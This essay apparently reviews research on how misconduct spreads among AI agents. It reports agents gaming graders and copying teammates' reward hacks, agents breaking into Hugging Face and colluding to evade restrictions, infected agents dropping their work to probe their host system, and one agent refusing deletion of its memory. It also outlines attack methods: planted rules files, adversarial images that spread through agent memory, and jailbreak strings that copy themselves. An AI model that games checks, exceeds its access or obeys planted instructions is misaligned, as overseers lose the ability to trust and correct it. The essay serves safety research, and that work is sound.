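People caused most of the harm directly. One researcher used false urgency to get a list of 124 emails from Ash. Another took the display name of Ash's owner, opened a new private channel and got Ash to delete its memory and instruction files. A third used a real privacy mistake by Ash to demand one concession after another, until it agreed to leave the server.

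People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners wanted them to work alone. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no increase in initiative after an upgrade fixed them. Early on, some agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner shut Flux down before learning that a person had been prompting them every few messages. When a researcher later told Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other, they continued for at least nine days.

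### What the agents passed to each other

The clearest case of one agent trying to manipulate another is the planted rules file described earlier, which also began with a person. The file was a "constitution" in an online document, and a researcher who could still edit it added special instructions as "holidays". On one holiday, Ash sent Flux emails that tried to manipulate it into shutting down. The document was also shared with Jarvis, which exposed that agent to the same instructions. Neither the emails nor the shared link shows that the receiving agent complied.

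The first version of the paper describes Ash as readily compliant. According to the later version, Ash refused about half the time, and the researcher reworded the instructions, sometimes based on Ash's objections, until Ash complied. This is much like PAIR's feedback loop, with a person rather than a model as the attacker.

In another test, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update on a simulated version of Moltbook. The update contained hidden instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false story about a data wipe. The agent decoded the instructions and refused. But when a researcher posed as Ash's owner and invented an emergency, Ash emailed a defamatory warning to all its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook. Ash may have complied because the request seemed to come from its owner.

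One exchange comes close to the case missing from Act I. During the privacy dispute, the researcher demanded that Ash delete its entire memory file. Ash refused, and another agent failed to talk it out of the refusal by arguing that wiping a memory isn't the same as ending an identity. This is only one example, though, and Ash was protecting its own memory rather than declining to help with a crime.

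Doug and Mira changed each other's behavior, or at least their stated plans. At a researcher's prompting, Doug taught Mira ways to download papers from a website that blocked automated visitors. Separately, a researcher asked each of them to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. After their owner sent a routine reminder to check email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug recognized the request in Mira's summary and warned that it was social engineering. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying with such requests from that researcher.

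Doug warned Mira without being told to, which makes this the study's best example of peer influence, and the influence was toward caution. But both agents ran on the same model and had the same owner, so a warning may have less effect between agents that have less in common. Mira's promise also isn't evidence of what it would do next time.

The two agents could also reinforce each other's mistakes. A researcher emailed them both, claiming to be their owner and saying an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They rejected the claim, and Mira congratulated Doug on catching it too. But they had checked it by messaging the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the researcher had said was stolen.

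## 2024 to late 2026: how misconduct spreads between agents

On Moltbook it was hard to tell why an agent misbehaved, or whether its owner had told it to. In an experiment, researchers can choose what each agent sees and check which part makes a difference. One agent might persuade another with arguments, or offer it help in return for something. An agent might also imitate others, or join them because they all want the same result. In the first large experiment, the agents' own software did the spreading, so none of these was involved.

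### An image that spreads through memory

*Agent Smith* simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images as well as text. Each agent had a role, a short record of recent chats and an album that usually held ten images. In every round, the program paired the agents at random, one to ask and one to answer. The questioner wrote a plan for the chat, and a search tool picked the image from the questioner's album that best matched the plan. The questioner asked about that image, and the answerer saved a copy in its album. When an album was full, each new image replaced the oldest one.

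The researchers slightly altered an ordinary picture so that the search tool would pick it regardless of the plan, and so that both agents in the chat would write a particular harmful text. They optimized the image against the same models the agents ran on. In a test with 256 agents and varied conversation, they put the image in one agent's album and did not intervene again. By round 16, about 81% of the agents were writing the harmful text, and by round 24 about 98% were.

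*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that in systems like this, the architecture does the copying. No agent here persuaded another to do anything. *Agent Smith* also tested a text prompt meant to persuade agents to produce and spread harmful content, but it infected none of them.

They modelled the spread with an equation like those used for epidemics:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

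In this equation, c is the share of agents carrying the image, t is the number of chat rounds, and dc/dt is how fast the share changes. β is the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to an answerer without it, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The product c(1 − c) is the chance that a random pair has a carrier asking and a non-carrier answering. The equation halves it because there is one pair for every two agents.

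If β is greater than 2γ, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few agents start with the image. If β ≤ 2γ, the share falls to zero. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2, it settles at 1 − 0.4/0.6, or one third. Raising γ to 0.3 puts the system on the threshold and ends the spread, but the share would take over 300 rounds to fall from one third to 1%, so a useful defense would need to go well past the threshold.

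Agents that forget faster have a higher γ. In one test, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the share of agents writing the harmful text in round 16 from 78% to 54%. The share still reached 90%, but about five rounds later than with the larger album.

The best-known result from *Agent Smith* is that one image in one agent's album reached nearly all of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. This is faster than the equation allows. Even if the image always gets passed on (β = 1) and no agent ever loses it (γ = 0), spreading from one agent in a million to 99% of them takes 2 × (ln 1,000,000 + ln 99), or about 37 rounds.

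To save computing, the researchers started with the image in 1,024 albums, about one in a thousand. From there, the equation gives about 23 rounds to reach 99% and 28 to reach 99.9%, so 27 to 31 is reasonable for an image that doesn't work perfectly. Starting with a single agent would have added around 14 rounds. The headline is therefore wrong about the starting point, but the main finding holds because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. By the same equation, a billion agents would take only 14 more rounds than a million.

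I'd be more cautious about the setting than the speed.

Agents rarely meet at random and show each other pictures, and real networks may run on models the attacker can't optimize against. Agents that carried the image also didn't always misbehave. Some weaker versions spread quickly, but the agents that had them stopped writing the exact harmful text.

### Text that copies itself

Text is harder to spread this way because agents tend to reword what they pass on. In *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave each agent a separate memory and had one attacker try to mislead the rest, for example about which restaurant was best. They first used GCG to find a string of near-gibberish that made the false statement easier to retrieve from memory. But agents dropped the string as they retold the statement, and by the third retelling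 the statement was no longer easier to retrieve.

So they added a second string that pushed the model to repeat the whole message word for word. The table gives the share of test answers that matched the attacker's false claim at the worst point in 150 rounds. Each figure is an average over groups that started with different shares of well-informed agents.

| Network | No attack | GCG string | With copying string |
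|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents, all connected | 16.8% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 agents, all connected | 13.2% | 32.3% | 85.2% |
| 20 agents in a line | 13.3% | 20.7% | 44.2% |
| 20 agents in a star | 14.4% | 20.0% | 38.9% |

Copying mattered most in the large group, where the attacker couldn't reach everyone directly. It helped less when the agents were connected in a line or star, probably because one agent that fails to repeat the message can keep it from reaching many others. This is a jailbreak only in a loose sense, since an agent that recommends the wrong restaurant hasn't broken its guidelines.

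In the equation, a defense has to lower β or raise γ. Some defenses do this by releasing a "cure" that spreads faster than the attack. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) objects that such cures make the agents' replies more alike and suppress the symptoms without really restoring the infected agents. A contagious cure also needs agents to keep accepting material from one another, which is the weakness the attack exploited.

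### Persuasion and rank

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether an idea could spread because agents adopted it and chose to pass it on. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One agent, which could only send direct messages, had a system prompt that gave it a belief and told it to spread it. To find prompts that worked, the researchers had a model rewrite them over several generations and tracked which spread best. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

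A love of whales spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents started a conservation project. "AI supremacy", the belief that AI systems should dominate people, spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one example, the infected agents stopped their assigned work and began probing the system they were running on.

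Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones, and few beliefs spread when the first agent could message only one other. Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible. A brief warning in the system prompt, much like the protective suffix that Hagendorff and colleagues tested, stopped nearly all the spread. Agents can therefore persuade each other, but here it took a prompt optimized for the purpose, and writing a belief in a memory file is usually very different from acting on it.

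Whether an agent complies can depend on the sender's status as well as the argument. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) gave pairs of agents unequal roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent then made a request that the other should have refused. GPT-5 complied 7.4% of the time when the request came from the higher-ranking agent and 5.2% when it came from the lower-ranking one. Across six models, the gap ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points.

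The effect went in the same direction for all six models, but its size is uncertain. Vijjini and colleagues report rates of 8.1% and 11.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B in their main results, but 5.5% and 7.3% for the same model in a comparison of model sizes. Human raters also agreed with the judge model only about 80% of the time. Some requests were as mild as telling a dirty joke, so even a real gap wouldn't show that a senior agent can order a junior one to do something dangerous.

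When the researchers told GPT-5 to show no such effect, its compliance fell to 0.3% or less for both ranks. The instruction seems to have made it refuse almost all harmful requests, not just ignore rank.

### Bargaining and social contact

The effect of bargaining is harder to isolate, because making an offer involves conversation, which may by itself make the other agent more likely to reveal a secret. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month on a forum like Moltbook with thousands of agents and found more privacy violations in social exchanges over several turns than in tests with a single question. To show that bargaining caused a leak, an experiment would have to compare conversations that include an offer with equally long and friendly ones that don't.

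### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on imitation, from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

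When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Later experiments varied what the agents saw. The figures below are all for a model called gpt-5.6-luna, but they come from several of these experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

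| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label, endorsed by the cheater in the chat | 63% |
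| A cheat with no label and an honest teammate's warning in the chat | 21% |

The endorsement did not increase cheating, although over a third of the agents were still honest without it, which left room for an effect. The warning, which named the faulty test and the rule, greatly reduced cheating unless the cheat already had an "accepted" label. However, Vaid had the model write the messages from a fixed prompt, and a more skilful endorsement might have worked.

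It's also unclear how much of the copying was social. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. With no example, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, and the example also showed them how to pass a test that honest code couldn't, neither of which requires a peer.

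Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on later problems. When they moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on seeing the earlier conversation.

To study how cheating spreads on a larger scale, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents were silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Some of that gap may come from neighbors facing the same pressures,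 since in another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail led 14% of agents to cheat. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

About four fifths of the agents in the study ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and other models behaved differently. Vaid found that when agents could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid notes that in *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

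### Cheats and objectors in a DeepMind swarm

In a Google DeepMind experiment, a cheat that the researchers had not planted spread among 100 agents. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematics problems, and were told not to bypass the checks on their proofs. Successful proofs went into a library that every agent could read. After about an hour, with 37 problems correctly solved, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library and later through private messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

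Nine agents used the trick readily, five used it after hesitating, 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed it. Of the 38 that knew about it, 14 cheated, a much smaller share than in Vaid's teams. This was a single run, so the difference could have many causes.

Some agents decided that the threat of disqualification was a bluff after seeing false proofs pass, which resembles the permission effect in Vaid's experiments. Competition also played a part, and it could lead an agent to cheat without anyone arguing that cheating was right. Each solved problem left the pool, so honest agents kept losing problems they were working on to agents that cheated with almost no effort.

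The objectors filed bug reports, warned others and proposed fixes, and one announced a boycott. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was watching the feedback channel during the run, and the agents couldn't remove false proofs from the library. Vaid's results suggest that the warnings also came too late, after the grader had accepted the cheat.

### Joining an attack with a shared goal

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began took part, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat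 evaluations*.

Messages helped bring agents into the misconduct. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. Anderson reports that some agents also gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

But many of these agents already shared the goal of finding a way to get a passing score on tasks that errors in the test had made impossible. Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, which would have made them easier to recruit. OpenAI had also used models with weaker refusals for cybersecurity requests, so the messages had less resistance to overcome. There was no comparison group of similar agents that never saw the board, so it's impossible to say how many would have attempted something like this alone.

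Clark describes a milder case from June, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions, again mainly to succeed at their own tasks.

OpenAI believes its training contributed to the Hugging Face attack, according to Anderson. It had trained agents to work under the direction of another agent, which may have taught them to defer to other agents more generally. If so, some of them may have joined the attack because a peer gave them a job, without needing an argument or a reward.
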